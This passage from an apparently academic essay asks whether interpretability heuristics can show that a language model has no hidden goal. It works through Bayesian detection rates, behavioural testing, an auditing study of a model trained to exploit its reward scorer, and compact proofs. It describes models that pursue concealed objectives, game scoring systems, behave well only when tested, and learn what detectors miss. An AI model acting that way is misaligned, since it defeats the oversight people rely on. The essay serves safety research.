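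Realists and supporters of full reverse engineering need the assumptions of modularity and readability to be true of the network. For realists, this includes some form of the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Falsificationists and statisticians could continue their work even if both assumptions were refuted, because that work includes finding out whether they hold. Pragmatists need to assume very little, but they can't claim much about anything they did not measure.

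### Can a heuristic show that a model has no hidden goal?

Suppose researchers examine a language model before its release, using modularity and readability only as heuristics. They look for a separate, describable part that represents a concealed aim, without claiming that a concealed aim would have to take that form. If they find such a part, their reason for looking there no longer matters much, because they can predict how altering it will change the model's behaviour, then alter it and check.

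Researchers who treat readability only as a working heuristic still depend on it when they search for a hidden goal and find nothing. A failed search for a readable part is evidence against a hidden goal only to the extent that such a goal would have shown up as one. That is an empirical claim about the model, and these researchers have declined to make it, so the heuristic alone does not justify concluding that the model is safe.

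Bayes' rule shows how much depends on the missing claim. Let *p* be the probability of a hidden goal before the search, *s* the chance that the search would detect one, and *f* the chance of a false alarm. After a search that finds nothing, the probability is

*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

Suppose the prior probability of a hidden goal is 10% (*p*) and the search has a false alarm rate of 5% (*f*). If the search would detect 90% of hidden goals and finds nothing, the probability falls to about 1.2%. If it detects hidden goals only as often as it raises false alarms, finding nothing leaves the probability at 10%. The researchers would report the same result in both cases.

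Ordinary testing can't easily make up for this. If a model behaves well on 3,000 randomly chosen prompts, we can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves on fewer than one in 1,000 prompts of that kind. A model that answers a billion prompts a day could still misbehave nearly a million times a day. The test also provides little evidence about unusual prompts, and a model with a hidden goal might behave well because it detects that it is being tested. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly argue that explanations based on behaviour must either leave out large parts of the input space or treat different inputs as if they were alike. They think guarantees about critical systems may require much more precise explanations than steering a model does.

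Researchers can estimate *s* by planting goals in models. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic did something like this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them about this training. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, using sparse autoencoders among other methods, while the team that could only talk to the model did not. Such searches can therefore succeed, but one planted goal is far too few to estimate a detection rate. A planted goal may also be easier to find than one that developed during ordinary training.

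A pragmatist could reply that we often trust detectors without a theory of how they work. Customs officers rely on sniffer dogs because the dogs have passed tests, and they don't need to know how the dogs recognise cocaine. This is a good defence of using a heuristic method whose detection rate researchers have measured. The safety claim then depends on that measurement and on the assumption that the new case resembles the tests. That assumption is hard to defend for hidden goals, because a model trained to avoid detection might learn what the method misses, just as smugglers can learn what the dogs miss.

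Full reverse engineering would avoid the problem because no unexplained part of the network would remain that could contain a hidden goal. But the explanation would have to be nearly complete, because the exceptions it left out could be the dangerous ones, as Hendrycks and Hiscott warn. With an explanation this thorough, researchers would also no longer be relying on readability as a heuristic, because they would have shown that this network has readable parts.

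One method lets researchers use a heuristic to obtain a guarantee without showing that the heuristic is true. *Evaluating Explanations* describes this method, *compact proofs*, which turns an explanation of a network into a formal proof of a lower bound on the network's accuracy. A better explanation gives a shorter proof or a higher bound. A bad explanation may lead to a long proof or a bound too low to be useful, but a valid proof never overstates the network's accuracy. Researchers can therefore use modularity to find a proof, because the proof's validity does not depend on whether the network is modular.

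Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees of this kind for large models. Accuracy on a set of inputs is also much easier to define than the absence of a hidden goal. Williams and colleagues ask what deception is and whether current models have the mental states that lying requires. To prove that a model has no hidden goal, researchers would first need to define a goal precisely enough to apply the definition to a network's weights and activations.
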